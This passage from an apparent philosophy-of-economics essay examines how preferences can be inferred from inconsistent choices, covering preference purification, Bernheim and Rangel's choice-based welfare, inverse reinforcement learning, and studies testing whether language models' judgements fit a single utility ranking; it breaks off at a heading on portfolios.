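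Some of the conditions are also clearly needed for measuring attitudes rather than for having them. The Zen monk may have opinions about the weather even though no bet could reveal them. Neth thinks that people who love gambling also have degrees of belief, since these help explain why they prefer the risky option.

The defender has a better case for the assumption that the two theorems share, which is that the agent prefers to have the better prize depend on the more likely event. Cherniak's argument that beliefs must guide at least some choices supports this assumption, but the argument requires only minimal rationality, not the full set of axioms.

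Elliott's theorem can't assign utilities to A, B and C if the three-option agent really has cyclic preferences among them. Elliott thinks an agent like this may well have preferences but no utilities, or at most utilities that depend on the context. An interpreter could leave out A, B and C and apply the theorem to the agent's other preferences, if those are orderly enough.

Neth's theorem allows cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers jam A to jam B, B to C, and C to A. It would also rather bet on the next marble being red than on its being black, when a winning bet gets it A and a losing bet gets it B. Since it prefers A to B, it must think red is more likely than black. It has to make the same judgement when the prizes are B and C, and when they are C and A. If it does so for every pair of events and satisfies the other axioms, it has a unique set of probabilities despite its cyclic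 preferences.

But both theorems start from preferences, and we have only choice percentages for the three-option agent. Suppose its ranking changes at random, so that it prefers A to B in 65% of trials and B to A in the rest. If it always thinks red is more likely than black, it will choose "A if red, otherwise B" over "A if black, otherwise B" 65% of the time. In the other 35% of trials, it will choose the second bet because that bet gives it B if red. An interpreter who assumed that it always preferred A would wrongly conclude that it kept changing its mind about the marbles. She could avoid this mistake by offering prizes that the agent always ranks the same way, such as a jar of jam and nothing. She would then learn how likely it thinks red is, but not whether it prefers A to B.

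## Separating people's preferences from their mistakes

Welfare economists judge a policy by how well it serves the preferences of the people it affects, and they usually infer those preferences from choices. When a person's choices conflict, economists have to decide which preferences the policy should serve. Thoma (2020) asks how they can do this without being paternalistic when people's choices vary with features of the context that don't seem to matter.

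The standard example is a cafeteria from *Nudge* (2008), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds a diner called Joe. The counter has cream cake and fruit on it, and Joe takes whichever is at the front. He would even pay a little extra for it. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter in the way that is best for Joe by Joe's own standards.

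Describing the options more finely won't help the director. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different options, Joe's choices are consistent, because he prefers front cake to back fruit and front fruit to back cake. But she needs to know how he ranks front cake against front fruit, and neither of her displays offers him that choice.

Real people behave like Joe. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for those sums. Both groups could go home with the same things. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational to value a mug so differently because of the way the deal is described, but the results don't show whether the sellers asked too much or the choosers offered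 too little.

Mistakes are easier to identify when the options differ only in price. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though they would clearly rather pay less. An economist can rank these tariffs by price, but has no similar measure for ranking the options when someone chooses between cake and fruit.

### What would Joe choose without his limitations?

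Sunstein and Thaler want to help people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls this approach preference purification. The economist treats some of a person's conflicting choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and counts that as their preference. If Joe took the cake because he didn't see the fruit, the director should consider what Joe would take if he saw both.

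Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turned this idea into a calculation, which Infante and colleagues examine. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks violate expected utility theory. The doctor fits the answers with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which a probability p gets a weight w(p) that may differ from p. The doctor then replaces each weight with the real probability to remove the supposed error.

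The Allais problem shows how much this can change. Suppose a woman's utility is 0 for winning nothing, 1 for winning a million and 1.2 for winning five million. Her probability weights are w(0.99) = 0.95, w(0.11) = 0.19 and w(0.10) = 0.18. In this model, the value of a gamble is the weight of the probability of winning at least a million, plus 0.2 times the weight of the probability of winning five million.

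| Option | Value with her weights | Value with the real probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure million | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: gamble | 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.986 | 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 1.01 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of a million | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of five million | 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.216 | 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12 |

Her weights lead her to give the popular answers. After the correction, she supposedly prefers the gamble in the first choice, so anyone acting for her would override her choice of the sure million.

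Infante and colleagues ask where her error was. The experimenter told her that the gamble had a 1% chance of paying nothing, and she would presumably give that figure if asked. The weights describe her choices well, but they aren't false beliefs that she used in a calculation.

Savage resolved the same conflict in the opposite way. In his version, he asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he changed his second choice to match. This is a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't show that he had preferred the safer option all along.

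### The agent inside Joe

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. They argue that the method works only if people have some capacity to form coherent preferences by error-free reasoning, and that economists assume this capacity without psychological evidence. They don't accuse economists of literally believing in the inner agent.

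Psychologists can explain Joe's choices without calling any one way of distributing his attention correct. Food at the front of the counter attracts more attention, and the more attention Joe pays to a feature, such as sweetness, the more weight he gives it. Kahneman made a related point in 1996, arguing that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether he would still take whatever was at the front. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how much health should count against pleasure. If they don't, he can take the front item because he feels like it, without making an error. His self-control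 would stop him only if he had concluded that the other item was better.

If a rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and the director couldn't discover it by studying Joe.

Hausman partly agrees. He thinks transitivity follows from what it means for one thing to be more valuable than another overall, so cyclic preferences involve an error. But he denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, so Joe could reason soundly and still have no preference between cake and fruit.

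Hausman still thinks we can sometimes find out what Joe prefers without assuming an inner agent. In his example, reported in *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets.

Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also value small pleasures and think that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in a mirror, but at the counter he might also regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Asking Joe which regret reflects his real preferences may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

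Hausman and Infante and colleagues are partly describing different people. If Joe regretted eating cake wherever anyone asked him, and never regretted eating fruit, Hausman's inference would be reasonable without assuming an inner agent. If Joe's regrets change with the setting, as his choices do, they don't show what he prefers. A researcher could check whether they change by asking him in several places, including the cafeteria. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect coherent hidden preferences, so they can accept that some people have them.

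Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that preference reversals make this difficult, because neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method. In a later paper, *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman writes that Thaler and Sunstein's use of purified preferences is inconsistent with evidence that people lack a stable ranking.

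*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can treat coherence as a standard for Joe's preferences without assuming that any process inside him produces coherent preferences. But Joe could meet that standard by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit, so it gives the director a reason to think something is wrong but no reason to move the fruit.

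The constitutive view doesn't help the director either. Sunstein and Thaler come close to it when they write that customers' true preferences "do not formally exist" if the display affects what customers take. But they also want to make people better off by people's own judgement, which is difficult if people have no judgement about cake and fruit. Davidson would let the director assume that Joe is largely coherent, but Joe can be largely coherent without ranking every pair of desserts.

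### Ranking only what is never passed over

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines welfare directly in terms of choice rather than hidden preferences. It calls x "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, if the agent never chooses y when x is available.

Their definition separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, which they call ancillary conditions. Let X be a menu of options, d an ancillary condition such as the display, and C(X, d) the set of options that the agent is willing to choose in that situation. Then:

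x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any relevant situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

When both cake and fruit are available, Joe sometimes chooses the cake and sometimes the fruit. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the director still doesn't know which to put at the front. If Joe never took a stale sandwich when cake or fruit was available, she could at least rank both above the sandwich.

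The relation is more useful when the conflict is limited. Suppose one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, matching the two medians. In either situation, she would take $8 over the mug and the mug over $3. We can therefore rank $8 above the mug and the mug above $3, but we can't rank $5 against the mug. If the two valuations were closer, fewer sums would be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their method approaches ordinary welfare economics as the inconsistencies shrink.

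For the three-option agent, P* ranks none of the options above another. In every pair, the agent chooses each option at least 30% of the time, so it never consistently rejects either one.

Davidson's tenant is more definite, because she always makes the same choice from the same set of houses.

| Houses available | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Large and medium | Large |
| Medium and small | Medium |
| Large and small | Small |
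| All three | Large |

She never takes the medium house when the large one is available, or the small one when the medium one is available. So large P* medium and medium P* small. But she takes the small house when choosing between small and large, and the large house when choosing from all three. P* therefore doesn't rank large and small, and the cycle disappears.

P* never has cycles if the agent has to choose something from every menu. Suppose that A P* B, B P* C and C P* A. From a menu of A, B and C, the agent can't choose B because A is there, C because B is there, or A because C is there, so it has nothing left to choose. This argument works for any agent that always chooses something, so the absence of cycles in P* is no evidence that an agent has coherent preferences.

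Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rank more options without overruling some of the agent's choices. If another method ranked fruit above cake, it would imply that Joe did worse by taking cake when he could have had fruit. P* never implies that a relevant choice was wrong in this way, so it often ranks few options for people whose choices conflict.

To use the relation, an economist must also decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. The cake would be just as sweet if the director put it on Joe's tray, so its place on the counter is part of the circumstances of the choice.

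This test suits a planner better than an interpreter. Sen's polite guest takes the small apple because it would be rude to take the big one. It wouldn't be rude if his host handed him the big one, so by this test the rudeness seems to be a circumstance of the choice too. The host can ignore it when deciding which apple the guest would enjoy, but an interpreter who ignores it will misunderstand what the guest prefers to do. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to separate circumstances from options differently, and their definition works however they are separated.

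### Which choices count?

Because P* leaves so much unranked, Bernheim and Rangel let economists exclude choices made in situations where people misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They want to cross safely but haven't noticed an oncoming car, so their choice to cross is a poor guide to what they want.

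Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if it is made in a suspect situation and conflicts with choices made in situations that aren't suspect. The person is mistaken about what her options are, and may have chosen sensibly given what she thought they were. Bernheim and Rangel would identify suspect situations using evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or a simple test of what the person knew.

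If Joe takes the front item because he doesn't see the other one, neither of his usual choices is reliable evidence of which item he prefers. The director would need to observe him when he has clearly noticed both. If he then always takes the fruit, she can rank it above the cake without assuming anything about an inner agent.

But Joe might see both items clearly and still find the one at the front more tempting. If the director excludes his choice of cake because its position gave sweetness too much weight, she needs to know how much weight sweetness should have. Infante and colleagues ask the same question about purification, and it also applies to Bernheim and Rangel's own work on addiction. They argue that drug-related cues disrupt the brain system that forecasts rewards, so policy should follow choices made without those cues. This is convincing only with independent evidence that the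 forecasts are wrong. Wanting a drug more when a cue is present isn't enough, since a hungry person also wants food more when she smells it.

Asking Joe which of his choices to respect may not resolve the question, because his answer would be another choice made in another setting, and someone would have to decide whether that setting was suspect. The same problem arises in experiments where people reconsider their choices, whenever their answers depend on how the experimenter asks.

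Following the majority of Joe's choices isn't enough either. If the director puts cake at the front on 200 days and fruit on 50, Joe will take cake four times as often only because of her displays. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may choose best in rare conditions, such as when someone explains the options clearly. For the three-option agent, following the majority in each pair also reproduces the cycle, unless we know what the agent would choose from all three.

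### Valuing the menu

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that better methods for finding coherent preferences will solve the problem. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he writes that the failures of rational choice theory are systemic, and that the best explanations of people's decisions may not rely on coherent preferences.

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, proposes that economists value people's opportunities instead. He starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. On his view, having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not their choices reveal an orderly ranking. A counter with cake and fruit is therefore better for Joe than one with only fruit, even if nobody knows which he prefers. Sugden also describes a market in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who aren't rational, and shows that the market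 satisfies his criterion in equilibrium.

Infante and colleagues connect this approach to a different idea of whom economists should advise. Economists often imagine advising a benevolent planner, who needs to know what is good for Joe. If they instead see officials as agents employed by citizens, they need to ask what Joe would want officials to do for him. He might know that the way food is displayed influences him and still want to choose his own lunch.

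The director can't use the criterion to decide where to put the cake, because Joe has the same food available either way. Two menus are also hard to compare when each has something the other lacks.

More seriously, people sometimes want fewer options. Ahmed's party guest, who always accepts another glass of wine but wants only one, may ask her host not to offer a second. Sugden could count the chance to make this request as an opportunity. But if the host forgets to ask and keeps pouring, she has more opportunity and drinks more than she wanted.

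*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it doesn't take enough from psychology. The article draws on self-determination theory, in which people need to experience their actions as their own. This could matter for Joe. Two cafeterias might offer the same food, but he may have less control over his lunch in the one that steers him with displays he doesn't notice.

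Constitutive and regulative theorists can both accept Sugden's reason for leaving cake on the counter, because his proposal doesn't depend on either view. They can do so even if they disagree about Joe's preferences. A constitutive theorist may conclude that he has no preference between cake and fruit, while someone who treats coherence as a norm may conclude that he has inconsistent ones.

### Coherence for the sake of a model

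Economists sometimes need a coherent ranking even when they doubt that the person has one. The doctor with the unconscious patient can't offer her a choice of treatments, and has to choose one even if P* leaves two unranked. Infante and colleagues suggest that the doctor could "regularise" the patient's answers, adjusting them to fit a model without claiming to have found her true preferences.

They compare this to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has exactly one home. Some real job seekers have two addresses and some have none. Researchers have to assign each of them a location, but nobody thinks it reveals where the person truly lives.

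Regularisation resembles the regulative view as method, because it uses coherence as a simplifying assumption. Thoma (2023) says in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. But Lee's interpreter gives up an idealisation if it stops helping her understand the agent. The doctor may keep using expected utility theory even after the patient's answers have contradicted it, because he needs a consistent way to decide. He doesn't have to think that the patient ought to have answered differently, because coherence is a requirement on his decision, and he has to fit the patient's answers into it as evidence.

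This makes the doctor's task more modest, but he still has to decide which answers to adjust. He could change the woman's Allais choices to favour the gamble both times, as Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker's calculation does, or the safe option both times, as Savage did for himself. If her treatment depends on which adjustment he makes, he should choose on grounds he can defend, such as how bad the worst outcome would be, and he shouldn't tell her family that he has discovered what she really wanted.

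## Inferring preferences by algorithm from flawed choices

The doctor with the unconscious patient had to decide for himself which of her answers to adjust. Computer scientists have tried to automate such decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to act in ways that increase it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and searches for the reward that best explains it, which then represents the person's preferences.

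The search needs an error model, because people don't always take the best action open to them. The most common one makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / the sum of exp(β × value) over all the available actions.

The value of an action includes the rewards the agent can expect later. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

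With two options, this rule is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, so it fits the three-option agent's percentages just as badly. An algorithm will still output values for A, B and C, so someone has to check the fit.

Other mistakes don't show up as a bad fit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette she smokes and still get her values wrong. The exponential rule treats errors as random, so whatever she does regularly looks like something she wants.

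### Many splits of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an algorithm could infer both a person's preferences and their errors without starting from a model of the errors. They call whatever turns a reward into behaviour a "planner", which includes all of the person's skill, carelessness and bias. The algorithm has to split the behaviour into a planner and a reward. They generously assume that it already has a record of what the person would do in every situation.

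Even with that record, every possible reward fits, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. For example, such pairs are easy to find for Davidson's tenant. She chooses the large house over the medium one, the medium over the small, the small over the large, and the large one when all three are available.

| Split | What she wants | How she chooses |
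|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | Each of her four actual choices scores 1 and any other choice scores 0 | She takes the highest score |
| Perfect minimiser | Each of her four actual choices scores −1 and any other choice scores 0 | She takes the lowest score |
| No aims | Everything scores 0 | She follows a fixed list with one house for each menu |
| Space first | Large, then medium, then small | She takes the best house, but a $400 difference in rent puts her off when there is no medium house in between |
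| Money first | Small, then medium, then large | She overlooks savings of $200, and with all three on offer she compares only houses next to each other in price |

All five splits reproduce her four choices exactly. The first three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe, which works for any behaviour. The last two are ones a friend might suggest. The perfect maximiser's scores apply to a house together with the menu it came from, so this split works the same way as redescribing A as "A when the alternative is B".

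The choice of split matters to anyone who has to act for her. A relative renting on her behalf should take the large house if she cares more about space and the small one if she cares more about money. Suppose he can't rule out any reward, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The large house might be worth 1 to her and the small one −1, or the reverse. Whichever he picks, he risks a loss of 2, the largest possible. If he tosses a coin, his expected loss is 1 in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible.

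### Would the simplest split be the right one?

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that favouring the simplest split doesn't help.

If a split fits, applying its planner to its reward computes the behaviour, so a program for the split can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The first three splits in the table can be built by adding only a few instructions to that shortest program, such as "score 1 if this is what she would do, and 0 otherwise". Those three are therefore always among the simplest splits, give or take a few instructions.

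The same goes for negating both the reward and the planner, which makes the split only two minus signs longer than the ordinary one. The resulting agent wants the opposite and always chooses what it wants least, like the woman who prefers tea and perversely chooses coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible split is more complicated than the silly ones. The proof does not show this, but they argue for it informally. A sensible account of a person has to include how strong each bias is in each setting, and why, for example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. And after a very long time, nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

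All this could be true even if a sensible split were the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If a person's brain contains something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, a program that imitates both might be shorter than any other program with the same output. The silly splits would then have to include that program and so be slightly longer. Similarly, physicists could describe the world as a bare list of events with no laws, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

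Armstrong and Mindermann's best argument against this is that a sensible split contains extra information about how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, while in the silly splits the shortfall is the same everywhere. Unless there is a short way to calculate those shortfalls from the behaviour, the sensible split must be longer. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence for the conjecture. The upside-down split is a harder problem, because it differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, and program lengths depend on the programming language. One could even invent a language in which the sensible split was a single symbol.

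The result also doesn't make people unpredictable, since all five accounts of the tenant predict the same behavior. They differ on what would be good for her and what she would do if she stopped making mistakes.

The result also applies only to evidence from behaviour. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and stays in with a very strong hand, although Bob is betting as if his were stronger. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when her chances are good or when they are bad. But brains don't have labelled variables, and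 even in a program we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

This should encourage anyone who thinks preferences are states of mind, since the split may be a fact about how the agent works. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an algorithm given only behaviour still needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, because we often agree about what someone else wants.

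### Assuming a particular bias

Evans and colleagues make an assumption of this kind. Their agents discount the future hyperbolically, which in the simplest version means dividing a reward's value by one plus the delay. Suppose an agent can have 6 now or 10 one step later. The 10 is now worth 10/2 = 5 to it, so it takes the 6. Three steps earlier, the 6 was worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the 10 was worth 10/5 = 2, so it would have planned to wait. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same factor for every step of delay, never produces a reversal like this.

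A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, while a "sophisticated" one does. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small street map. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

Alice's walk makes little sense without the bias, because another branch of the doughnut shop was nearer to where she started. Suppose that branch was three steps away, and the road she took reached the second branch after four steps and the café after five. Let u be the value of doughnuts to her and v the value of the café.

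- When she set off, she preferred the café to the nearer doughnuts, so v/6 > u/4, which means that v is more than 1.5 times u.
- At the door of the second shop, she preferred doughnuts at once to the café one step later, so u > v/2, which means that v is less than twice u.

She therefore values the café between 1.5 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts. An algorithm that does not model her bias would have to attribute one of her two decisions to chance.

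The real model infers the bias instead of assuming it. It compares many possible agents, with different values, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, by calculating how probable each would make the observed steps. It inferred that Alice was either very erratic or naive, with a moderate preference for the café. It can also allow for false beliefs. If a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

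Evans and colleagues then compared the model with people in two experiments. In the first, 120 volunteers were told that the agent knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 volunteers who were not given this background wrote their own explanations. The three leading kinds of explanation for each walk matched the model's, although temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences.

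The third experiment was the hardest test. Fifty volunteers saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the volunteers thought so too. Evans and colleagues report this as a majority, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. But for 27 people out of 50, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95% margin would be about 14, so the volunteers may have been evenly divided. About half of them still didn't simply go by the more frequent choice, which is interesting, though some may have been guessing.

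The model's agreement with volunteers shows that it makes some of the assumptions that people make. It can't show that the model infers preferences correctly, because the walkers were invented and had no preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Same bias, different values

Later work has shown that even knowing an agent's correct bias may not be enough to infer her preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a woman who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise and enjoy the benefits, or go home. The first row of the table shows her rewards, and the second shows those of another woman, invented for comparison.

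| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Second woman | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both women divide future payoffs by one plus the delay, and both are naive. At the start, the first woman values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. The second woman likes having a membership card and dislikes exercise. Joining is worth 1 to her and exercising −1, so she also joins and goes home.

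The gaps in value between the options are the same for both women at each stage, so the exponential rule predicts the same usual choices and the same mistakes. With a β of 1, each joins 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time, so we can't tell them apart however long we watch. But without discounting, the first woman would gain 13 by exercising, while the second would do best to buy the card and go home, so a friend who wanted to help should push only the first to go to the gym.

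Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly every environment they consider, for any true reward the person might have, another reward would produce the same behaviour under her way of discounting but different behaviour under another way, provided the two ways treat the first step of delay differently. So even with unlimited data and the right model of her bias, an algorithm can't work out what she would choose without that bias.

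Their proof assumes a fixed environment, but here a new choice could help tell the two women apart. If the gym offered a card that didn't let its holder in, the first woman would refuse it and the second would buy it. Researchers have studied how combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for people who discount exponentially. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse, because their silly splits fit what the person would do in every environment.

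### When an agent misreads its options

An agent may also choose badly because it misunderstands the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI adviser that may misread a menu and then recommends its favourite option from the menu as it understood it. For example, someone who asks for the best paper in economics might get one from a political science journal. The results apply equally to a human adviser.

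Suppose an assistant confuses three jams. It fetches B when asked for A, C when asked for B, and A when asked for C. With more than one jam on the list, it makes the same substitutions and picks the one it likes best.

| Jams on the list | Jams it considers | What it fetches | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B and C | B | It prefers B to C |
| B and C | C and A | A | It prefers A to C |
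| A and C | B and A | A | It prefers A to B |

The assistant ranks A first, then B, then C. We can infer its substitutions from the lists with only one jam, and then use them to infer the ranking from the longer lists. Someone who took its choices at face value would have concluded from the first row that it prefers B to A, and couldn't have explained the second, where it fetches a jam that wasn't on the list.

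This works because of a condition that Kops and Tsakas call double monotonicity. If I(S) is the menu S as the agent understands it, the condition is that I(S) is contained in I(T) exactly when S is contained in T. They prove that the agent can then misread menus only by consistently swapping the options' labels. If the condition holds and the agent picks its favourite from what it sees, its choices determine both the labels and the ranking.

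Weaker conditions let us infer less from an agent's choices. If we require only that adding options to a menu never makes the agent overlook something it would otherwise have considered, its choices usually reveal part of its ranking. If we require only that it never considers anything off the menu, its choices reveal nothing about its ranking, because it may have noticed only the option it chose.

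The stronger assumption can also be false. The tenant's choices rule it out, because swapping labels can't produce a cycle among three pairs. Her choices also rule out the intermediate condition if she takes a house whenever it is the only one available. The model doesn't cover the three-option agent, because it allows only one choice from each menu. Kops and Tsakas leave percentages to future work.

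### Language models as interpreters

If people share assumptions about what others want, an algorithm might get them from a large language model, which is trained on human writing. Several systems now give such a model a person's description of what they like, prompt it for numerical judgements on the person's behalf, and fit a utility function to the answers. This works only if the answers are consistent with each other.

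In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' judgments about a person's preferences are consistent with each other. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find it as good as another.

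Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one, and both cost $250. These estimates imply that the person would prefer the morning flight until it cost $100 more than the evening one. If the model's direct estimate of that difference is $60, no single set of dollar values fits all three estimates.

Ford and colleagues wrote three descriptions of a person's tastes for each of three types of item, which gave nine groups of questions. They asked each of the 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would largely cancel out. For every model, they rejected the claim that all nine groups of answers could be fit by utility functions, even with a different function for each group. Five of the models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

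With that many answers, a test can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the errors is more informative. With the best-fitting utility function, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

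These inconsistencies needn't come from the person, who supplies only a fixed description. A researcher who fitted preferences to the answers could easily mistake the interpreter's incoherence for the person's. But people give inconsistent prices too, as the sellers and choosers of mugs did. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so the study doesn't show whether the models are worse than people, or which of the models' answers a real person would endorse. It also assumes that paying an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

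### Charity or hypothesis?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result fits Davidson's view that an interpreter has to bring assumptions about rationality to the evidence. They show that even a complete record of behaviour can't replace those assumptions. But it doesn't follow that a person's preferences exist only if the assumption used to find them is true. The interpreter also doesn't have to assume that the person is coherent. Evans and colleagues learn what Alice values by assuming that she makes plans and abandons them.

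Behaviour can test some of the assumptions behind these algorithms more than others. No choice could refute the assumption that people generally choose what they want more over what they want less, because reversing both the planner and the reward always gives the same behaviour. Kops and Tsakas also rely on this assumption. Their jam assistant would behave the same way if it had the opposite ranking and always fetched the jam it liked least. Since a preference has to be connected with choice, this assumption is the best candidate for a constitutive principle, but it is much weaker than the coherence axioms.

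Claims about how people go wrong can be tested and revised like other hypotheses. For example, someone who takes 6 over 10 at every distance doesn't discount as Alice does, so an interpreter who assumed they did should change the model. Lee thinks idealisations should work this way.

It is harder to test whether a pattern in someone's choices is an error at all. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that the first woman will want to exercise when she joins and want to go home when she arrives, but this doesn't imply that she was right when she joined. An interpreter who treats the discounting as a mistake is siding with her earlier self, just as economists who practise preference purification side with one of Joe's choices.

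An interpreter can also keep assuming that an agent has a single ranking, whatever it chooses, by attributing any choice that doesn't fit to a bias. For example, the interpreter could say that the three-option agent is biased toward C when the alternative is A. Like a redescription, such a bias is worth keeping only if it predicts other choices.

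## Whether a language model's choices fit one ranking

Ford and colleagues described a person to language models and asked what that person would pay. Other researchers describe no such person and ask the models which act is worse or which investment to take. A model asked the same question again often gives a different answer, so the results look like the three-option agent's record. In this section, "prefers" and "ranking" describe patterns in those answers. Whether the patterns show that a model really has preferences is a separate question.

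### The usual test

The experimenter lists items and repeatedly asks the model to choose between pairs of them, in separate conversations. She varies the wording and the order of the options, because both can change the answer. She then finds the single utility for each item that best fits the choices. She can use the Bradley-Terry model or the similar Thurstone model, in which each item's utility varies at random around an average. Finally, she checks whether the utilities predict choices between pairs she left out of the fit.

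In *Utility Engineering* (2025), an early and influential study of this kind, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone models to language models' choices between possible states of the world. They found that larger models' choices fitted a single set of utilities better and contained fewer cycles.

Utilities can predict choices well even when the choices violate the conditions for a single scale. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 85%. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts the usual choice in every pair. But if the choices came from a single scale with the same noise for every pair, the model would choose A over C at least 90% of the time, as strong stochastic transitivity requires. Twenty trials per pair would be too few to tell 85% from 90%. With 2,000, chance could hardly explain the difference, but the ranking would still predict the choices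 just as well.

A ranking may predict a model's choices well even if the model usually picks the lower-ranked item in some pairs. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, so a ranking that gets 20 of them wrong still predicts the usual choice in over 98%.

### Choosing portfolios

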